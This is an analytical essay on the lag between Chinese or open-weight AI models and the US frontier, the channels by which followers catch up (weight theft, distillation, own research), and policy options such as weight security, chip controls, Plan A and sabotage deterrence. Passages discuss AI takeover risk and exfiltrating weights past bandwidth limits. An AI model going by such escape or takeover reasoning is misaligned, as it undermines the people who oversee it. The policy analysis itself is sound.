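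Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models' hacking skills by giving them 70 short tasks and having them attack simulated company networks. Its July 2026 paper, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, concludes that V4 and GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, were four to seven months behind. Models from January to September 2025 had been six to ten months behind. The new range understates V4's lag, because V4 did worse on the main network test than an American model that was seven months older and wasn't at the frontier even then. AISI gives the network results less weight because it has fewer such tests.

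CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) and yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) also measure GLM-5.2, and together they show how much the result depends on the measure used. Yaroslavvb uses an index of mostly public benchmarks.

| Measured by | What the test covers | American model at the same level | Lag of GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| yaroslavvb | General index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
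| AISI | Short hacking tasks | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI | Hacking | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI | All fields tested | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| AISI | Long attacks on simulated networks | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

The trend in the overall lag is unclear. CAISI's estimate fell from eight months to six between its two reports, but the second report leaves out the abstract puzzles, one of V4's weakest areas. The trend in hacking is unclear too. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page reported a lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.3, the best open model on its hacking index. That lag is at the long end of AISI's range. The same page reports a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly from photographs.

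A gap between models can look smaller in percentages than in months. The Next Web (2026), citing Stanford's AI Index, reported that the American lead had collapsed to 2.7%. The figure comes from a leaderboard on which people choose between two answers, and the best American model led the best Chinese one by 39 points. Under the usual formula for such ratings, people would prefer the American model about 56% of the time. They prefer GPT-5 to its smaller version, GPT-5-mini, about as often, so these votes barely reflect differences that show up on harder tests.

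All these measurements compare released models. If the leader tests a finished model for three months before release and the follower for only one, a measured lag of six months means a real lag of eight. The measured lag would also shrink if the leader kept its best model in-house, even though the follower had gained nothing.

### What would tell the channels apart

A six-month lag could come from a stolen model that took six months to put to use, a distillation campaign followed by a training run, a newly hired researcher who needed six months to rebuild a method, or the follower's own discoveries. Other observations can narrow down the cause, but each has another explanation, sometimes an innocent one.

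| Observation | Channel it points to | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The follower suddenly draws level, then slips back | Weight theft | A breakthrough of its own |
| It is good at what the leader's model answers and poor at what that model refuses | Distillation | It didn't work on those skills |
| It does well on familiar tests and badly on new ones | Distillation | It trained for the familiar tests |
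| Its model writes like the leader's, or gives the leader's name as its own | Distillation | The web is full of the leader's text |
| It improves soon after a new model goes on sale | Distillation | The launch showed what was possible |
| It gains a skill whose outputs no outsider could obtain | Own research, leaked secrets or weight theft | A partner of the leader gave it access |
| It published the method before the leader revealed anything | Own research | An early leak |

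The public record shows no sudden jump of the kind that weight theft should produce. By Epoch AI's measure, no Chinese model had come within four months of the frontier. The best Chinese model also keeps coming from a different company. CAISI rated Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the best in November 2025, DeepSeek's V4 replaced it in April 2026, and by June Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model anywhere. A company with a stolen frontier model should have kept the lead for longer. A state could still be keeping a stolen model for its own hackers, and tests of commercial products would not reveal it.

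The record doesn't fit a simple distillation story either, because the number of requests Anthropic detected doesn't predict who is closest to the frontier. MiniMax sent most of the requests counted in Anthropic's February disclosure, but none of these leading models is MiniMax's. DeepSeek, which built V4, had by far the smallest campaign, and Z.ai was not among the three companies accused. The companies behind the leading models may have distilled through channels that Anthropic missed, or learned from one another's open models.

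Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) use much more compute for experiments than for their final training runs. This suggests that their own research contributes to their progress, since a company that only copied would hardly need so much experimentation. But some of those experiments may be attempts to rebuild other people's methods, which also takes trial and error.

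### Reasoning models after o1

OpenAI released o1-preview, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024. DeepSeek's R1 followed four months later. By comparison, an open model took more than a year to match GPT-4, according to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations and speculates that training o1 took ten times as many.

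DeepSeek's paper credits reinforcement learning for R1's reasoning ability. DeepSeek trained a first version, R1-Zero, from its own base model without any worked examples of reasoning, and the model's score on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from about 16% to over 70%. The training used GRPO, an algorithm DeepSeek had published in February 2024, seven months before OpenAI released o1-preview. OpenAI also hid o1's full reasoning, so DeepSeek couldn't simply buy reasoning traces and train on them.

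This is good evidence that DeepSeek did much of the work itself, though it doesn't rule out all help. The released R1, unlike R1-Zero, was first trained on several thousand worked examples, and the researchers acknowledged that the web pages used to train their base model included answers written by OpenAI's models. OpenAI later complained that DeepSeek employees had harvested its outputs, but that doesn't establish that R1 depended on them. Weight theft is very unlikely, because DeepSeek published the design and weights of both its base model and R1, which would have made a copied American model hard to disguise.

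The launch of o1 probably helped followers by showing that long reasoning was worth the compute. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners achieved soon after the first one did. Several laboratories released reasoning models within months of o1. Earlier, a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release. Neither case required access to the leader's files. A leaked hint about o1 could also have saved DeepSeek time, but nobody has produced evidence of one.

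Reasoning models released after R1 can't show whether their developers could have built them without help. From January 2025, anyone could read DeepSeek's method, download the weights and train on R1's full reasoning traces. A Chinese or European company that caught up later that year may have needed neither outputs from American models nor discoveries of its own.

### Kimi K3 and its rivals

The White House accused Moonshot in July 2026 of distilling Anthropic's Fable model for Kimi K3. Later that month, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) provided the first independent test of the model's hacking skills. K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated network attack, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. But when evaluators gave it 41 real flaws in the software behind Chrome, it never produced an exploit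 that could run an attacker's code, while the best American models did so for an average of 20.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the model's weakness at writing exploits. This is plausible because American companies block many hacking requests in the public versions of their models. A model trained mainly on the permitted answers would write good ordinary code but poor exploits.

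CAISI found the opposite pattern in GLM-5.2, which was four months behind in hacking and six months behind overall. If blocked answers explain K3's weakness, Z.ai must have taught GLM-5.2 hacking some other way, through its own training or from a source without the blocks. K3 could also have scored low because Moonshot put little effort into exploits. To choose between these explanations, evaluators would need equally careful measurements of K3's other skills, but the two institutes tested only hacking, with a small set of benchmarks.

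The tests do suggest that GLM-5.2 was tuned somewhat to familiar benchmarks. Z.ai placed the model's coding ability between Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, which Z.ai could not have practised on. Either distillation or ordinary training aimed at public tests could produce this pattern.

Chinese developers' papers generally attribute their progress to new designs and training methods. Kyle Chan, in testimony to the House committee on competition with China, pointed out that American researchers recognise many of these as genuine innovations. Like Toner, he thinks distillation explains only part of Chinese progress. The papers are good evidence that the developers can do original research, but they do little to rule out copying, because a company that trained on stolen answers would have no reason to say so in its technical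 report.

So the evidence on K3 supports a mixture of its developer's own research and possibly distillation, in unknown proportions. A better test is how soon Chinese models match the jumps in hacking ability that AISI saw in April 2026, some of its largest, from Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners, and the public version of GPT-5.5 has safeguards against misuse, so a follower would find it hard to collect the answers needed for distillation. Epoch AI's October figure put GLM-5.3 at roughly the frontier's March level, just short of those jumps. If Chinese models make the same jump by the end of 2026 or soon after, distillation can hardly be the main reason. A much longer delay would suggest that distillation had mattered, or that this jump takes more compute than Chinese developers have.

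### Could followers have done it unaided?

Epoch AI's newsletter discusses three ways in which a company with a tenth of the leader's compute might keep up. The follower seems unlikely to discover better methods faster than the leader, because experiments need compute too. Copying the leader's methods helps, but the leader can also copy the follower's, and a new training run takes perhaps three months, during which the leader keeps improving. Training on the leader's outputs looks like the strongest explanation, since it might cut the compute needed several-fold, though probably not tenfold.

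How much is left for distillation to explain depends on how fast the compute needed for a given capability falls. Aschenbrenner's estimate, that better algorithms cut it to a third each year, is at the low end. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, has estimated that it falls 16- to 60-fold per year for followers catching up to a level someone else has already reached. If the compute needed falls by a factor *r* each year, a follower with 1/*c* of the leader's training compute reaches the leader's present level after ln *c* / ln *r* years.

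| Fall in compute needed per year | Lag with a tenth of the compute | Lag with a sixteenth |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 25 months | 30 months |
| 16-fold | 10 months | 12 months |
| 60-fold | 7 months | 8 months |

If the fall is threefold, unaided followers would be more than two years behind, so the measured lags of four to eight months would require a lot of outside help. If it is 60-fold, a follower could get nearly that close without outside help. The case for or against distillation as an explanation for the lags therefore depends heavily on this rate.

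The high estimates can't show whether followers would have caught up without distillation. A catch-up rate comes from the models that followers actually built, and some of those followers trained on the leader's outputs. If distillation made their models cheaper, the 60-fold figure already includes its effect.

The estimated rate at which training compute requirements fall also depends on which models are compared, as two pairs from Epoch AI's table show. DeepSeek's V3 of December 2024 scored higher than GPT-4 of March 2023 with less than a sixth of the training compute. This implies that the compute needed for a given score fell a little under threefold a year, or faster if V3's higher score is taken into account. R1's update of May 2025 matched Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was three months older, with an eighth of the compute. Over a year, that would be a fall of almost 4,000-fold,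 which is an implausible rate. DeepSeek's models already needed little compute to train, so most of the eightfold difference reflects differences between the two companies rather than three months of progress. Many of the compute figures are also guesses, and they leave out the experiments that came before the final training run.

Heffernan (2026), in *United States vs China*, reports an estimate in which the American think tank IFP tries to separate the effects of compute and distillation. A 16-fold American advantage in training compute should produce a lead of about 13 months, and distillation removes roughly half of that lead. The 13 months imply that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls 13-fold per year, slightly below MIRI's range. Halving the lead is equivalent to reducing the 16-fold compute disadvantage to a fourfold one, so distillation would have to cut the compute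 a follower needs by a factor of four, which agrees with Epoch AI's "several-fold".

The agreement would be more convincing if the half came from a direct measurement of distillation. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts the actual lag at six and a half months, exactly half of the expected 13. If IFP got its figure by subtracting the actual lag from the expected one, it attributed to distillation everything its calculation left out, including published research, hired staff, smuggled chips and good engineering.

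Compute can explain why the lag stays steady, but not why it is so short. Epoch AI guesses that the lag has changed little because the ratio between American and Chinese compute has changed little. It thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years and might widen. In *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) warned in late November of a lag of up to nine months and attributed it to export controls, the state of Chinese chips and the crackdown on distillation. Because all three are changing at once, we couldn't tell from a nine-month lag how much the loss of access to American models' outputs had added to it.

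### The scenarios' lags against the measured ones

*AI 2027* and Veld's version of it are specific enough to score for 2026.

| Assumption about 2026 | Scenario | Measured on released models |
|---|---|---|
| China's best project is six months behind | *AI 2027* | 4 to 8 months |
| China is more than six months behind | Veld | 4 to 8 months |
| Other American companies are three to nine months behind | *AI 2027* | About three weeks to three months for the closest rivals |
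| Two American rivals are one month behind | Veld | About three weeks to three months for the closest rivals |

The six-month lag for China fits the data well, and Veld's slightly longer lag fits equally well. Veld was more accurate about the American rivals. On Epoch AI's index, OpenAI matched Google's November 2025 model in about three weeks and Anthropic passed it in eleven. Google retook the lead two weeks later. The margins of error are several points wide, so the three companies were practically level for much of the winter.

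Mythos Preview, which most customers couldn't buy, changes this picture less than one might expect. CAISI tested it alongside GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in the same month. Mythos Preview was clearly better at building exploits and repairing software, but GPT-5.5 was about equal on PortBench and slightly ahead on a set of hacking puzzles. So OpenAI could not have been many months behind, even though it had little chance to learn from Mythos Preview's answers.

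A scenario can predict the right lag without being right about its causes. *AI 2027* bases its six-month lag for China on the state beginning to pool its companies' chips and research, and on spies regularly sending home American secrets. Real Chinese developers reached a similar position as separate companies that publish many of their best models, and at least some of them trained on the outputs of American models, a practice called distillation. The scenario gives distillation almost no role, so if it had also left China's chips scattered among companies, it would presumably have needed a longer lag.

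AI 2027's more demanding prediction, which has not yet come due, is that the stolen Agent-2 cuts DeepCent's lag to two months by August 2027. Because neither side in the scenario sells its best model by then, benchmarks of released models might miss the change.

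## Which protective measures work under which assumption

A company has to choose its defences before anyone knows which channel its rivals depend on most. Most defences close only one or two channels. The table rates eight defences, assuming competent use.

| Measure | Weight theft | People and secrets | Distillation | Open release | Independent replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardening weights | Strong | Weak | None | None | None |
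| Vetting and separating staff | Partial | Partial | None | None | None |
| Policing accounts and outputs | None | None | Partial | None | None |
| Withholding models | None, and theft becomes more tempting | None | Strong for that model | Strong for that model | Weak: hides what is possible |
| Controlling chips | Partial: limits use of the copy | Partial: limits use of the methods | Weak | Partial: limits large-scale use | Strong for a while |
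| Sabotage, or the threat of it | Partial | Partial | Partial | Weak | Partial, if the follower has few sites |
| Agreement between states | Partial | Weak, but leaks may matter less | Partial | Strong, if all leading developers are covered | Strong, while inspectors can find the chips |
| Preparing society | No delay, little warning | No delay, little warning | No delay, some warning | No delay, a known date | No delay, often the longest warning |

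Securing model weights does little except against weight theft (the first column), because a follower that hires researchers, buys the model's answers or runs its own experiments doesn't need the weights. Aschenbrenner still considers it essential. In the "Lock Down the Labs" section of *Situational Awareness*, he warned that even North Korea could steal AGI if lab security stayed on its 2024 course. Vetting staff helps against weight theft too, since an insider could steal the weights.

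Policing accounts can't stop followers from gaining capabilities through open release, because a banned laboratory can distil a published model instead. *Red Lines* (2026), a report on Chinese AI, counts at least seven Chinese developers with highly capable open-weight models. These models are probably less useful for distillation than the best American ones, so policing accounts still has some value.

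Chip controls have an entry in every column because a follower needs compute whichever way it gets a capability. They matter least for distillation, where part of the computation runs in American datacentres, and most for independent replication, which takes many experiments. Even there they only delay the follower. In an older projection by CNAS, the cost of training a model of a given capability falls about 1,000-fold in five years, or about fourfold a year. At that rate, if controls triple a follower's costs, as Aschenbrenner estimated, the follower arrives ln 3 / ln 4 years late, or about nine and a half months. The delay is longer if the follower never gets better chips, since they account for part of the fall in cost.

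Preparing society doesn't slow any follower, but how much warning people get depends on how the capability spreads. An open release is public. Distillation usually can't start until the leader sells the model, and by then the public has seen the capability too. Theft can happen without anyone noticing, and a government may not learn that a rival has a capability until the rival uses it. Anyone who expects theft should therefore start preparing when the leader builds a capability, not when it goes on sale.

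### The price of a wrong guess

In the simple model of a steady leak, a follower working at half the leader's pace settles four months behind, measured in research at the leader's original pace, if an eighth of the gap leaks away every month. If the leader gives up a tenth of its research speed to protect its weights, but the leak consists of methods that staff carry to the follower, the leak continues and the gap shrinks by a fifth, to (0.9 − 0.5)/0.125 = 3.2 months. If the leader instead gave up the same tenth for measures that halved the leak, the gap would grow to 6.4 months.

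Blocking accounts can go wrong in a similar way. Of the two followers compared earlier, the leader might gain six months over a year on the one that relied on copying, but barely one month on the one that did nearly all its own research. It would turn away the same honest customers in either case. The leader might also believe that closing the accounts had made its lead safe, and slow down when it shouldn't.

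The opposite mistake is to assume that rivals will replicate everything and so leave the weights poorly guarded. This is harder to correct, because a company can start policing accounts next month but can't get stolen weights back. Weight security can therefore be worth the money even if theft is not the most likely channel, especially since it takes so long to build.

### Withholding the best model

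Keeping a model in-house prevents followers from getting its capabilities through distillation or open release, but not through theft, leaks or their own research. It makes theft more tempting, though a company without customers for the model can also shut off more outside connections. It also keeps followers from learning that the capability is possible, which delays replication a little unless word gets out.

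A follower may still get some of the model's capabilities indirectly. If the company uses its withheld model to train a smaller public one, anyone can distil that smaller model. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI industry secure unreleased models is a national security priority* warns that Chinese companies that got access to an unreleased American model could distil it directly into smaller, cheaper ones, as DeepSeek did with R1, and so get around American chip controls.

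That last step goes too far, because the follower would still need chips to train the student, run it and improve it. DeepSeek also owned its teacher and could query it as often as it liked. An intruder would have to generate hundreds of thousands of answers on someone else's machines without being noticed, or copy answers the model had already written for the company's staff. But an upload limit meant to protect the weights would do little to stop an intruder who had the text from sending it out.

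A company acting alone can withhold only the skills in which it is clearly ahead, as Anthropic's Mythos Preview shows. GPT-5.5 was about equal to it at rewriting programs in CAISI's tests, so a follower that wanted this skill could have trained on GPT-5.5's answers instead. The follower would have lacked an equally good substitute only for building exploits, where Mythos Preview was clearly better.

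When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September, it withheld features instead of the whole model. It said the public version would refuse advanced hacking requests and only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities. This approach keeps most of the revenue, but followers can still use most of the model's answers for distillation. Hacking draws on ordinary programming skill, so a student model trained on Astra's permitted answers might pick up part of what OpenAI held back. Kimi K3 failed to write a working exploit in the July tests, which suggests that the part a student doesn't pick up could be large, if K3 did learn from American models.

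Epoch AI's October figure put the best open-weight model just short of Mythos Preview's jump in hacking ability. A six-month delay is within the usual lag, so the figure can't yet show whether withholding Mythos Preview worked. It provides almost no evidence about Astra's restricted features, because it came only weeks after Astra's launch.

A company that withholds its best model loses revenue it could spend on chips. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain can bear this loss because Agent-2 triples the pace of its research. A company whose model helps its own research less loses more and gains less by withholding it, and its customers may go to a rival that sells its best model. Partners with early access can use the delay to fix their software, which is useful if followers are going to catch up anyway. But withholding also prevents most outside researchers from testing the model.

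### Secrecy and oversight

The AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* objects to secrecy mainly because of the loss of scrutiny. It argues that secrecy makes it more likely that people lose control of the system and that a few people gain too much power. In response to the worry about rivals, it says that they will race as hard as they can whatever the leader announces, and that the Chinese government will find out anyway. It draws a comparison with the Manhattan Project, which kept its work secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union.

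This answer assumes that spies can steal a company's secrets, as they do in *AI 2027*, where Chinese spies know what Agent-2 can do but the British government doesn't. Secrecy then keeps out only the people who might have objected. If a company had removed the spies inside it, secrecy would also hinder the rival, and protecting the lead would conflict with letting outsiders check the work.

Toner thinks the conflict is smaller than companies make it seem. She told the Senate that five kinds of information would be valuable to disclose:

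- the results of tests of a model's capabilities and risks
- the goals and specifications that developers train it to follow
- the developer's reasons for considering its safety measures sufficient
- data on how much the company uses AI in its own research
- reports from whistleblowers

Hardly any of this overlaps with the trade secrets that rivals want, such as training recipes and model designs. For example, a rival can't build a model from its test scores. Toner also wants better legal protection for whistleblowers, because existing laws mostly cover reports of illegal activity and a dangerous project may be legal.

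Disclosing what is on her list has almost no downside if followers depend on theft or distillation. The downside is somewhat larger if they replicate, because they can learn from a test result or a figure for automated research which line of work succeeds. Cottier guesses that such a hint saved followers about six months in the case of GPT-3. But a company that sells the model already gives everyone the same hint, so disclosure adds little.

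Toner's distinction between three audiences helps with the remaining conflict. A company can publish its model's goals, send the results of bioweapon tests to the government, and let an independent auditor examine sensitive details on its premises under a confidentiality agreement. But the auditor could also leak these details, and the public has to trust the auditor's judgement. The AI Futures Project tries to avoid the need for this trust in its next plan.

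### Plan A: publish the methods and guard the weights

In *AI 2040: Plan A*, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without intervention. Kokotajlo and colleagues recommend that the United States and China delay it by a decade through an agreement that doesn't require either to trust the other. They also recommend keeping model weights secure, even against states, and publishing almost everything else about AI research, including algorithms and code.

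The *AI 2040 transparency plan*, a supplement to the scenario, gives up on protecting algorithmic secrets because it considers this "incredibly difficult" against a top-priority state operation. It guesses that under full transparency, about 67% of algorithmic progress would reach hidden projects. The rest wouldn't, partly because some progress lies in large datasets that would stay secret. The share would fall to about 47% if researchers worked inside a guarded boundary but could go home, and to 14% if they and the auditors had to stay inside and couldn't communicate with anyone outside. The plan calls these guesses very rough and notes that they don't come from security experts. Its main answer to leaks is to have developers discover fewer new methods.

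In the Plan A scenario, all research would take place in datacentres that can send out only about one megabyte of data a second. Researchers and the public would bid for this bandwidth, and a copy of all outgoing traffic would go into a public database. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who wrote some of the scenario's text, says that getting weights out over the network would take decades. At that rate, it would take decades only if the file were larger than about 600 terabytes. Agent-3's ten-terabyte file would take less than four months, but a thief would have to win most of the auctions and hide the weights in traffic that anyone can inspect.

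Plan A holds followers back mainly by controlling chips. The two governments would jointly control the supply of new chips, trace an estimated 98.5% of existing ones and move them to datacentres that both sides can inspect. The blogger reports that the team calculated a secret project using the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage. He thinks the monitoring technology could be ready in one or two years. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) gives a slightly more cautious estimate, that states could verify rules for datacentres within a few years if they made a serious effort. They would need special hardware in the datacentres, plus a jointly verified datacentre that can check computations without revealing private data.

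*AI 2027* is a forecast, so any advice in it is implicit, but that advice is rather different from Plan A's. In the forecast, OpenBrain guards both its weights and its methods, and reduces the number of people who know the methods. In the ending where humans regain control, the government also uses emergency powers over the supply of compute. Plan A keeps the weight security but abandons secrecy about methods and deliberately lets other companies and countries catch up. A short lead is dangerous in the forecast because it discourages a pause, but it does less harm in Plan A because the agreement stops everyone at the same level.

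If a new method let a small cluster do the work of a large one, secrets would matter more than chips, and publishing the research would give every hidden project the one thing it lacked. The team recommends transparency because it worries more about bad regulation than about covert projects, so its own reasoning would then favour a closed option or a ban on large-scale AI research. Astral Codex Ten concedes that an agreement without trust becomes impossible once ordinary academic hardware can train a dangerous model.

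The plan would change less if it assumed that capabilities reach followers through a channel other than chips. It already includes security for model weights, so a greater risk of theft would mainly be a reason to strengthen that security. Distillation would remain possible because customers would keep their access to frontier models. But a follower that wanted to train a large model on those models' answers would need a large datacentre, which inspectors would be monitoring.

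China's interest in signing also depends on how it expects to obtain frontier capabilities. Astral Codex Ten argues that a tie would suit China because it is losing the race. If China expected to steal the winning model, or to match it soon through its own research, it would gain less from a tie. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* adds that Chinese leaders could fully understand the risks and still prefer weaker AI of their own to a consortium that exposes their research and loosens the Party's control.

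Plan A's creators put the chance of something like it happening at only 5 to 20%, according to an interview with Kokotajlo published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026). Kokotajlo also sees about a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if it does happen. The Institute for Progress, the think tank behind the earlier chip estimates, recommends a more modest start, in which Washington would use its AI dialogue with China to write joint guidelines and prepare verification. That would commit neither side to Plan A, and it would be useful whichever channel turns out to matter.

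### Slowing down in one country

Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. This reverses the order in Plan A, where the agreement with China comes before serious domestic regulation. He changed the order because he thinks Chinese progress largely depends on American progress, so slowing American progress would also slow China's.

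The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, from August 2026, describes four options. The simplest is a temporary halt, which the government could enforce by making companies spend all their compute on serving customers. A second would reserve perhaps 70% of compute for customers and 25% for published safety research, leaving 5% for making models more capable. A third would let companies use an AI model for their research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. The fourth, which the team prefers if a government could run it well, is a ceiling on risk, with the risk estimated by outside assessors who have the same access as employees.

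According to the post, the American lead is four to eight months, but much of China's progress comes from distillation and from algorithms that Americans discovered. China would therefore need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. These figures imply that China would advance at a third to two-thirds of its usual pace if it had nothing new to copy.

How much time a halt would gain depends on how Chinese developers acquire frontier capabilities. If they did all their own research, they would catch up in four to eight months. If they could steal the weights, a halt might gain no time, because they would have the American model as soon as they copied it. The AI Futures Project admits that American companies are far from secure against states, and suggests slowing capabilities while rushing to improve security. This could even lengthen the American lead later, because racing ahead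 with poor security might give China superhuman AI right after the Americans have it.

If distillation matters, two of the options could help followers. A rule that 70% of compute must serve customers keeps models on sale, so followers can keep collecting answers to train on. Under the nine-month rule, the public would probably get a model before its developer is allowed to use it for AI research. The team welcomes this because it gives society time to respond, but followers who distil would also get the model early. A Chinese developer four to eight months behind might then do its research with AI at least as good as the AI American developers are allowed to use for theirs, although the Americans would still have more chips for experiments.

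When to slow down also depends on the channel. The team would rather spend the extra time late, when better AI can help with safety research. But if theft and distillation are easy, it sees a case for spending more of the time at lower capability levels, which leaves competitors less to copy.

The extra time is meant to lower the risk of an irreversible AI takeover. In the example for the risk ceiling, that risk is 75% at full speed, when AI would take 18 months to get from automating all coding to outperforming the best human experts at nearly everything. Regulation would reduce the risk to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. The example converts this to a risk of roughly 1% per month for each of three leading companies. That adds up to 42% over 18 months, but 60% if the companies also use the spare year. Keeping the total near 40% over the longer period would therefore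 require a stricter monthly limit of about 0.6% per company.

If distillation and American algorithms are decisive for China's progress, the case for waiting for China before pausing is weaker. In *America First*, mtslive points out that people call for global coordination because they think China might otherwise overtake the United States. A follower that depends on the leader's discoveries can catch up with a leader that pauses, but would struggle to get far ahead. If the follower does its own research, it can get far ahead, and a long pause would be safe for the leader only under an agreement.

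### Deterrence by sabotage

Without an agreement, a rival can also try to hold the leader back. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang expect states to threaten to do this. A country that races for superiority endangers the others whether it loses control of its AI or succeeds, since success would let it threaten their survival. Rivals may therefore covertly interfere with its training runs or physically damage its datacentres. The three compare this to nuclear deterrence, in which neither side dares to strike first.

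The argument for deterrence doesn't require the follower to have a way of catching up, because a country that can stop the leader doesn't have to match it. But that country does need information about the leader's project. If the leader removed every spy and published nothing, a rival couldn't tell a dangerous training run from an ordinary one, and might attack too late or for no good reason. Someone who relies on deterrence should therefore want the leader to disclose roughly what it is doing, while someone who fears the loss of algorithmic secrets has reason to tell outsiders as little as possible.

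Sabotage seems cheap enough for the threat to be believable. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* describes an April 2025 report by the consultancy Gladstone AI, which found that some attacks costing less than $20,000 could paralyse a datacentre. But a small group could also afford such an attack, and the victim might blame a rival state.

If theft is what lets a follower catch up, the follower has less reason to destroy what it can copy. In *AI 2027*, the Americans, who are in the lead, turn to sabotage after the theft, and Dean forecasts that their attacks will achieve little until late in the year. To protect its lead, the leader would need to attack before its own AI makes such attacks effective.

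The threat of sabotage hardly works under open release, because nobody can sabotage every computer that holds a copy. Independent replication weakens the threat only when there are many capable developers. Two countries with a few huge datacentres each can threaten one another, but once a start-up can afford the training run, there are too many sites to watch, and most of them belong to people outside the stand-off.

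Plan A also includes a threat of destruction, but for a narrower purpose. Kokotajlo wants both countries to be able to destroy the datacentres built since the agreement if it collapses. Otherwise a new race would start with perhaps ten or a hundred times as much compute as the old one, and would go even faster. Under Plan A, the two sides agree in advance on what they would destroy, and inspectors already know where it is.
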